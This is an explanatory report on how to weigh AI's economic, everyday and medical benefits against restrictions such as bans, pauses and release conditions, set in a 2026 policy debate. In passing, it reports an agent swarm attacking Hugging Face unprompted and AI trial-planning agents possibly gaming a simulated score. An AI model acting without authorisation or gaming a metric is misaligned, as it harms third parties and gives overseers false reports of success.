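# How to weigh AI's potential benefits when deciding whether to restrict it

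## The choice to be made and the terms used to describe it

A restriction on artificial intelligence is any rule or choice that slows its development, pauses it, or limits who may use a model. Every restriction means giving up some benefits to avoid some harms. The benefits range from an hour saved on paperwork to cures for major diseases and much faster economic growth, and the harms from fraud and cyberattacks to human extinction. They are hard to weigh because most of the benefits people argue about, and the worst harms, have not happened yet. Governments and companies still have to choose, and they argued about the choice publicly in the autumn of 2026.

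### The dispute over pacing

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on his industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

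He wanted more time because he thinks an extra year or two to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their builders intend) before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. He was also frank about what is at stake in a delay. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

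Within days, the heads of rival firms agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic had, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Two days after endorsing the call, Musk announced the next four versions of his own model, according to a column in El Espectador, *La paradoja de frenar la IA*.

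President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, citing the race with China and growth. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he said at the United Nations he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the calls as fearmongering.

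Other critics worried about competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicted that costly rules would stifle new firms and protect the incumbents that had asked for them. The column in El Espectador made the same point and added that harm done by AI makes headlines, whereas nobody blames regulation when a medicine is found three years late.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted more than a slowdown. Their bill, which they summarised in September 2026 in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written its rules. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its chances may have changed since, because the Democrats won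 both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought the proposed waiting periods were far too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

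In the same essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked him to separate these reasons by saying whether he would want a pause if every country joined it. If he would, his objection is about China. If not, it rests on the benefits and his confidence in safe development, and somebody needs to estimate them.

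### Five kinds of restriction

People disagree partly because they use "slow down" to mean at least five quite different policies, each with different downsides.

A permanent ban gives up any benefits that only the banned systems could have provided, and the size of that loss depends on how the ban defines those systems. Sanders and Casar's definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Researchers usually use "AGI" for AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds them. A ban on systems that "match or exceed" people would cover both, and would probably give up much of the medical and economic gain that Amodei hopes for.

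A temporary pause postpones AI's benefits, so the harm from the delay depends on its length. The 2023 open letter that made the idea famous called for six months. Sanders and Casar set no end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using today's AI. The proposal acknowledges that it would forgo beneficial capabilities, and for a seventy-year-old patient, a pause of decades would be nearly the same as a ban. Other pauses would begin only when triggered. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous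 capabilities and stop when a model fails.

A slower pace lets development continue but spreads it over more time. The November essay suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible authority could extend, before a company may use a much stronger model to improve the next one, as Mynavi News reported. One such wait has little effect, but waits for five generations in a row would delay all later benefits by 300 to 450 days if each held up progress for its full length. That is an upper bound, since engineers can do other work in the meantime.

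Conditions on release let a company build what it likes but require it to test the model, publish the risks or admit outside evaluators before the public can use it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends such conditions. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary version, under which developers share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* rightly argues that holding a model back for testing is not pacing, because capabilities inside the company keep growing. Users lose the benefits for as long as the tests last. The protection is also partial, because a rule about release alone would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running on an unreleased model.

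Limits on who may use a model apply once it is finished. OpenAI first offered its GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users, and Musk's idea of withholding capabilities from the public is similar. A clinic without access gets none of the benefit that a hospital with access gets in full, so who has access matters more than the total benefit.

Restrictions on developing stronger models leave existing ones in use, and researchers and businesses can still find new uses for them. Rodriguez (2026) makes this point in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, and observes that many people hear "slow down AI" and picture someone unplugging ChatGPT. It is therefore a mistake to count the whole present value of AI as a loss from a pause.

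### The basic terms

*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a new treatment has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of causing 20,000 deaths. Its expected value is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 20,000 = −1,100 lives, so by this measure using it is worse than not using it, even though it would very likely save lives.

The *counterfactual* is what would happen without the restriction, and every effect of a restriction is a difference from it. If a model that would help 1,000 patients a week is delayed by six weeks, 6,000 patients miss out on that help, but the rest of the model's value remains because it still arrives. Economists can call this loss the *delay cost*. If a rival launches an equally good model after two weeks, the loss falls to 2,000 patients. The counterfactual also includes what happens in other countries.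 ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. On that estimate, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, so not all the benefits and dangers would arrive there on the old schedule.

A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. At 3% a year, $100 in ten years' time counts as about $74 today, and postponing a $100 benefit by a year costs about $3. At 1%, it costs about $1. A low rate therefore makes the loss from delay look small and the loss of the distant future look enormous, so much of the argument for caution can depend on the choice of rate without readers noticing.

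The *value of a statistical life* lets people compare deaths with money. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. US policy uses a figure of about that size. The figure scales up what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and is not the price of any particular person's life. At $10 million per death, a delay that causes 1,000 deaths counts as a loss of $10 billion.

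An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The term includes permanent rule by AI systems, even if everyone survives, but excludes a pandemic that kills a tenth of the world's population, because the survivors could rebuild. Models that count deaths can account for extinction but not for a permanent loss of control.

*Average* and *marginal* benefit are easy to confuse. Suppose the first generation of a model saves an office worker 100 hours a year, and the second saves 10 more. The average benefit is 55 hours per generation, but the marginal benefit of the second generation, meaning what it adds to the first, is 10 hours. A restriction that blocks only the second generation would lose those 10 hours. The marginal benefit can also be larger than the average. If a pause holds back the first model to find a cure for some cancer,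 that model's marginal benefit is far larger than that of any earlier model.

### Why benefits and risks cannot be estimated apart

The economist Charles Jones, who built a model that weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction, notes that the AI that could bring the largest benefits is also the AI most likely to be dangerous. This difficulty arises throughout the subject because the same capabilities can help or harm. A system that can find a flaw in a bank's software can repair it or exploit it. One with enough knowledge of biology to design a drug also has much of the knowledge needed to design a pathogen.

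A toy calculation shows what this does to an estimate. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI turns out to be powerful: it is worth 100 units if all goes well, and it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that wipes out the benefit. In the other it turns out to be weak, is worth 10 units, and has a 0.1% chance of doing the same. An analyst who estimates benefit and risk separately gets an average benefit of 55 and an average risk of 5.05%, and multiplies 55 by 0.9495 to reach 52.2. The correct figure works through each future in turn: half of 100 × 0.9, plus half of 10 × 0.999, which is 50.0. In symbols, with B for the benefit and p for the chance of catastrophe,

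E[B(1 − p)] = E[B] × (1 − E[p]) − Cov(B, p).

The last term, the covariance, measures how far benefit and risk rise together, and here it is 2.2.

An error of 4% is minor. It is worse to take the benefits and the risks from different futures. An enthusiast who pairs the benefits of powerful AI with the risks of weak AI gets 99.9, while a pessimist who does the reverse gets 9. Both can cite a respectable estimate for each number. Plenty of public argument makes this mistake, for example by weighing cures for most diseases against the risks of today's chatbots.

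The link between benefit and danger need not be fixed. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a set chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build it. thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, which seems fair regarding the chance of building superintelligence safely. Still, the point matters for what a restriction has to achieve, because a delay that only postpones powerful AI postpones both its benefits and its dangers. In the long run, a delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to make the same capability less dangerous. For this reason, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

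### The order of the steps

A complete weighing takes the questions in roughly this order, since each answer feeds the next.

1. Name the restriction: what it forbids, for how long, and which companies and countries it binds.
2. Estimate the benefits of AI, in everyday life and work and then in medicine and science, keeping models that exist apart from models that do not.
3. Compare the world with the restriction to the counterfactual, and count only the difference. This gives the cost.
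4. Estimate how far the restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe, for the same kind of AI that supplied the benefits in step 2. If that is too uncertain, turn the question round and work out the break-even risk reduction, the fall in percentage points that would just repay the cost.
5. Vary the length of the delay. The best answer may be neither zero nor for ever, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the problem to choosing when to have a risky operation.
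6. Decide whose benefits count: only those of people who will exist whatever we choose (the person-affecting view), or also the good lives of people whose existence depends on the choice (the impersonal view).
7. Ask whether the probabilities are solid enough to bear a calculation. Where they are not, a precautionary principle, which permits or requires action against a serious threat before anyone has proved it, may do better, and so may a rule that keeps options open until more is known.
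8. Write the rule itself, including what would tighten or lift it and who may use the finished model in the meantime.

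## Estimating everyday and workplace benefits

Most people who use a chatbot pay nothing for it. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures an economy by what people pay, so it includes almost nothing for the evening a parent saves when a chatbot explains a tax form. Economists need another way to value such help. They have plenty of measurements of AI's effects at work, but most count what workers do, which can differ a lot from what customers get.

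### What people would accept to go without AI

The standard measure of the benefit from a cheap or free service is consumer surplus, which is what the service is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a $20 service has a surplus of $10. If the service were free, the surplus would be $30.

Economists can ask people who already have a product how much money they would accept to give it up. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, notes that this amount needs no correction for the price, because a person who gives up a paid product also stops paying for it. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, explored doing this online by offering people money to lose access to various digital goods.

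Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to 1,908 American users of AI in March 2026. They asked each person to imagine giving up every AI tool for a month, starting the next morning, in return for a sum of money. Each respondent saw a single offer, which a computer drew at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and answered yes or no. This is easier than naming a price, and since different people see different offers, the share who refuse at each price traces out a demand curve. The researchers fitted the curve

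Pr(accept $p) = Λ(α + β ln p),

where Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and α and β are fitted to the answers. The median value, at which half of users would accept, is exp(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals from $0 to $500. (A person who would accept $80 but no less refuses every offer below $80, and so adds 80 to the area.) The total follows by multiplication:

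$124.50 a month × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year.

Collis and Brynjolfsson earlier estimated the benefit to consumers at $97 billion for 2024, in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis calculates this as 82.3 million users × $98 per month × 12 months. The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen reports the newest figure, $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users.

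The 2024 figure is less reliable than the later ones. About half of the users in Collis's data would have refused $3, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a December 2024 sample of 502 people whose median was only $0.52.

Even the later totals depend heavily on a minority of respondents. The mean in March 2026 was $124.50, but the median was about $11. About 12% of respondents refused even $500. The researchers capped every value at $500, so this group accounts for about $60 of the mean, or nearly half. If these people would have required $1,000, the national total would rise by about $83 billion, or nearly half. The survey didn't measure how much they would have required.

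Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up. People may answer carelessly when no money changes hands, but this doesn't necessarily inflate the total. Collis reports that when the offers for Facebook were real, people's valuations were 3.5 times their hypothetical ones. A month is also a short time, and someone who could manage without AI for four weeks might want far more than twelve times as much to go without it for a year. The researchers multiplied by the number of users aged 18 to 64, which leaves out older users.

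My reading of these flaws would be that they point mostly upwards, towards a true value above $183 billion.

The total is also limited as a guide to restrictions because it measures the value of access to AI of any kind. People who use several AI products do not value access measurably more than people who use one, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect this is because the products are close substitutes. Most users would probably be little worse off if they lost one model but kept the others.

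Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) calculates that the $97 billion equals about 0.33% of American GDP, but rightly warns that the two figures measure different things. An analyst also can't simply add consumer surplus to gains in output, because doing so may count some benefits twice. Almost half of the respondents in March 2026 used AI for their jobs. An accountant who would want $200 to give it up may be thinking of the hours it saves her at work, and her firm's output already reflects those hours.

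### What software developers produce with AI

Software offers the best evidence on work, because developers took up AI early and every step of their work leaves a record.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its developers to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure of output was the pull request, a proposed change to a program that colleagues review before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

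Some of that rise would have happened anyway. To isolate the part due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their preferred estimate is a 46% rise. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave rises of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. That is plausible, but developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use.

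With more pull requests to review, each reviewer's load doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while AI reviewed more of them. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. If AI increased the number of pull requests by a factor of 1.46, it added about 14 per developer in April 2026, at roughly $60 each in AI fees. That is little compared with an engineer's salary, provided the changes were worth making. The researchers checked that developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces, but they could not measure the value of the added code.

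In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With the full set of tools, including agents that work on their own, adopters wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are bundles of related changes, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the finished versions that people can install, rose by 30%.

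Demirer and colleagues then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of new apps never reached even a modest number of users. The data exclude software that firms write for their own use, where the gains might be larger.

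Other studies of code also find modest effects. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this raises quarterly code output by 3.6%. In a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, cited by Demirer and colleagues, experienced developers were 19% slower with AI. That trial used older tools, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

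### Why tasks, output and value come apart

Finished software needs both code and human judgement, and extra code is of little use if nobody has time to check it. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can stand in for another. A value of zero means that it cannot do so at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI's output and human effort, which is low. With equal weights on the two inputs, chosen for simplicity, that value gives

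Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is final output, A is what AI supplies and H is human effort, all starting at 1. Doubling A raises Y by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%. Almost all of the gain arrives early, and after that more code does nothing until people find more time for review, or AI becomes good enough to need less of it.

Extra output can fail to benefit users because their attention is limited or because the additional apps are poor. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which explains the flat usage figures. If the cause is limited attention, good new apps may find users later, and the benefit is only delayed. If the cause is poor quality, much of the 30% rise in releases was worth very little. Either way, anyone who treats the 180% rise in commits as the benefit of AI will greatly overstate it.

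The evidence outside software is similar, though thinner. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two uses, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, similarly judge that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, though they expect large effects in time.

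These benefits are hard to estimate partly because American national accounts have no line for AI, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* explains. The paper's indirect estimates depend on when AI is assumed to have become widespread.

### From tasks to the whole economy

To forecast the national effect, economists usually start from a simple product:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those where firms use it × cost saving × labour's share of costs.

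"Productivity" here is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The formula is based on Hulten's theorem, under which cutting costs in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the percentage cut times that part's share of the economy. If AI saves a quarter of the cost of work that makes up 4% of GDP, total productivity rises by 1%.

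Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used this approach to reach a famously low estimate. He took 20% of tasks as exposed to AI, 23% of those as profitable to automate within ten years, a saving of 27%, and a labour share of 53.5%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula that year and got 6.8%, about ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with Acemoglu's and with those of a newer paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which has three scenarios running to 2030. Charles Jones weighs growth against extinction in other work. Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject, published the newer paper.

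| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Total gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

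(Korinek and colleagues state the savings as logarithms, which the table converts into percentages.)

Their extreme scenario is nearly twenty times their modest one, even though no single input differs by more than a factor of three, because the three inputs are multiplied together. All three depend on how capable AI becomes and how fast firms adopt it. The same two assumptions explain the range of estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7 economies with slow adoption, and up to 1.3 points with fast adoption and wider capabilities, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026).

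Other current estimates fall between these extremes. Cunningham (2025) lists a Penn Wharton budget model forecast of 0.15 points a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects up to 0.9 points a year for the United States. Such figures are directly comparable only if they use the same measure, because gains in labour productivity (output per hour) come out higher than gains in total factor productivity. In the OECD's earlier *Miracle or Myth?*, gains of 0.25 to 0.6 points in total factor productivity correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity.

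Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low, mainly because adoption is running ahead of what he assumed. His inputs imply that firms will profitably use AI for 4.6% of the economy's tasks after ten years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys finding that AI already supports between 1% and 7% of working hours. The comparison is loose, because supporting an hour of work is much less than automating it at a profit, but the 4.6% figure leaves little room for eight more years of growth. The extreme scenario looks too high, because it requires AI to do nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030, and national statistics show no sign of that yet.

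Better knowledge of AI's capabilities might not settle how large its economic benefits will be. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, in which the median member of every group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%. When asked to assume very rapid progress by 2030, experts forecast annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Disagreement about AI's capabilities explained only about 5% of the variation in their forecasts. Most of the variation came from disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, which is where bottlenecks matter.

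With American GDP at about $29 trillion, a gain of 0.66% would be worth $193 billion a year, close to the newest estimate of consumer surplus, and a gain of 13.4% would be worth $3.9 trillion. Changing three inputs that nobody can yet observe can therefore make the estimated economic benefit twenty times larger, so analysts should show the result for more than one set of inputs. Governments have already begun to rely on such forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office added a productivity adjustment to its baseline in February 2026, and CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* calculates that if the recent gains prove temporary, federal borrowing could be $2.2 trillion higher over ten years.

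### Benefits and losses outside the totals

The task formula covers savings on work that firms already pay for. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that it therefore omits the most important channel, faster research, which could double productivity growth. Medical discoveries would come through that channel and need a separate estimate.

It also omits help that people would not otherwise have bought. Suppose a tenant receives an eviction notice and cannot afford a lawyer. If a chatbot tells her that the notice is invalid and she keeps her home, no firm has saved any money and GDP hardly changes. Consumer surplus should capture some of this benefit, since more than half of the users in the March 2026 survey sought practical guidance from AI. But it probably captures too little. In an ordinary month, the tenant might accept $20 to give up her access, because she does not know that the notice is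 coming and because $20 matters more to her than to a rich person. An analyst who cares about need could give extra weight to benefits for poor people, or count outcomes such as evictions avoided. The analyst would also have to subtract the harm from bad advice, which the surveys do not measure.

Consumer surplus also leaves out some losses, such as the harm to people who become dependent on chatbots or lose skills they used to practise. Nor does it subtract the extra money everyone pays for memory chips and other goods that data centres need. Carollo and colleagues think these price increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation.

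The largest omission is the harm to workers who lose their jobs. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $50,000 a year and replaces her with AI that costs $20,000 a year. The formula gives a saving of $30,000 a year, which is correct if she moves at once to another job at the same pay. If she is out of work for a year, the economy produces the same output as before but has spent $20,000 on AI, so it is $20,000 worse off that year. If she then finds a job at $40,000, the economy gains $20,000 a year, which makes up the loss by the end of the second year. These figures leave out the distress of unemployment and the fact that the firm gets the saving while the clerk bears the loss.

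Job losses from AI seem small so far. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and Goldman Sachs' chief US economist does not expect displacement to speed up before 2028, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*. But the losses grow with the benefits in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, reported in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the modest scenario, GDP is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI, with little effect on jobs. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3% larger and unemployment is 4.6%. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% larger and nearly 12% of workers are unemployed.

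The people who lose may also differ from the people who gain. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, said that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones it makes more productive. In the survey's rapid scenario, the richest tenth of Americans hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, and about 10 million fewer people have jobs. An estimate that adds up dollars counts $1,000 as equally valuable to a shareholder and to a clerk who has just lost her job.

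## Estimating medical and scientific benefits

People expect more from AI in medicine than in almost any other field. Estimating the medical benefit requires looking at each step between a discovery and a patient's treatment, and asking how much time AI could save or how many failures it could prevent.

### From a discovery to a life saved

A new medicine typically takes 10 to 15 years and more than $2 billion to develop, according to the newsletter essay *Must AI cure cancer?*. The cost has roughly doubled every nine years. This trend is called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) because it is the reverse of Moore's law, which describes computing getting cheaper.

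Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein that a drug could block or activate to change the course of a disease. AI can search genetic data for targets much faster than people can, but it can't yet reliably predict whether blocking or activating a target will make patients better.

Chemists then need a molecule that acts on the target without poisoning the patient, and AI saves the most time at this step. The usual path from target to first human trial often takes three to six years, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. For rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The actual saving is smaller than the difference between these figures, because the 18 months exclude the remaining safety tests required before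 a human trial.

Phase I trials check safety in a small group of people, phase II trials test whether the drug works in patients, and phase III trials confirm the result in many more patients. For cancer drugs, the three phases average 10.8 years, and fewer than 5% of drugs pass them all, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

AI can match patients to trials and predict which trials will fail, but *TrialDesignBench* (2026) finds that it has made little progress in choosing a trial's statistical design. In *ClinicalReTrial* (2026), AI agents rewrote trial plans and raised the predicted chance of success by 7.4 percentage points on average. The study scored the new plans only in a simulation, so the agents may just have learned what raises the simulated score. AI also cannot shorten the five years it takes to measure five-year survival.

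Regulators then review the results, which usually takes about a year in the United States. AI could speed up the paperwork. Slow approvals led to deaths in past decades, but today there is less time to save in the review than in the trials.

The last step is uptake, which requires somebody to make the drug, pay for it and get it to patients. AI may help cut costs, but it can't ensure that governments fund clinics.

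If discovery takes 4.5 years, trials take 10.8 and review takes one, a new drug takes 16.3 years to reach patients. If AI made discovery instantaneous, patients would still wait 11.8 years, only 28% less. Halving the length of trials would save more time. *Must AI cure cancer?* reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to save about three years overall, half of it in early discovery.

Some benefits don't require most of these steps. Topol (2026), a cardiologist, expects AI to improve health through more accurate diagnosis and better prevention, neither of which depends on a new drug. Rodriguez similarly thinks today's models could transform medicine if people made full use of them.

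### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Most claims about the success rates of AI-discovered drugs go back to one paper. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) examined the drugs of biotech companies founded around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 compounds with phase I results had succeeded, as had four of the ten with phase II results.

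The historical rate to compare them with depends on the source and the diseases it covers. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) gives figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) gives figures for neurology and psychiatry from the data company Citeline. The last column multiplies the rates for the three phases.

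| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA figures | 70% | 33% | 25–30% | 6–7% |
| Citeline, neurology and psychiatry | 48% | 29% | 51% | 7% |
| AI-discovered drugs | 88% (21 of 24) | 40% (4 of 10) | no record yet | unknown |

With so few drugs, chance matters a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the phase I rate is about 69% to 96%, which is well above the Citeline rate, but its lower end roughly matches the FDA's. For phase II, the interval is about 17% to 69%, so AI-discovered drugs could be much worse or much better than ordinary ones at this stage.

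The gap between the two phases makes sense biologically. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule that AI is good at designing, such as safety and how the body absorbs it. Phase II tests whether the theory about the disease was right, and AI has not yet made those theories more reliable.

Even the phase I result may overstate AI's benefit. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that much of the data comes from the companies themselves, and that they call a drug "AI-discovered" whether AI was used at one step or throughout.

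*Must AI cure cancer?* reports that Goldman Sachs looked at roughly 100 AI-developed drug candidates and put their overall success rate at about 10%, against 6% historically. Any overall rate depends on an assumption about phase III, where AI-designed drugs have no track record. ProMarket explains that Boston Consulting Group, which produced the 2024 analysis, assumed phase III success would stay at its historical rate and concluded that AI's net effect was positive but modest.

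The 10% figure could be right even if AI were no better than people at finding drugs that work. If phase I success rises from about half, the historical norm that ProMarket gives, to 21 in 24, the overall rate rises by a factor of 1.75 even if success rates in the later phases stay the same. That is slightly more than the whole increase that Goldman reports, though Goldman also reports gains in phase II.

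Goldman also expects AI to cut development costs by 25 to 30%. That would be worth having, but because costs double every nine years, a one-off cut of that size would reverse only about four years of increases.

### Rentosertib and other candidates

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The candidate closest to approval is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. AI both picked the drug's target, a protein called TNIK that helps drive scarring, and generated the molecule.

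After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico tested the drug in a small phase 2a trial. It enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, on top of their usual treatment, as *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes. The volume of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Side effects included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

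A rise in lung capacity is striking because the disease normally reduces it. But each group had only about 18 people, and testing three dosing schedules made it more likely that one would look good by chance. Twelve weeks is also too short to learn whether patients live longer. IntuitionLabs reports a phase III trial, which should be far more informative. A similar phase 2a trial, with 60 patients, is planned for the United States.

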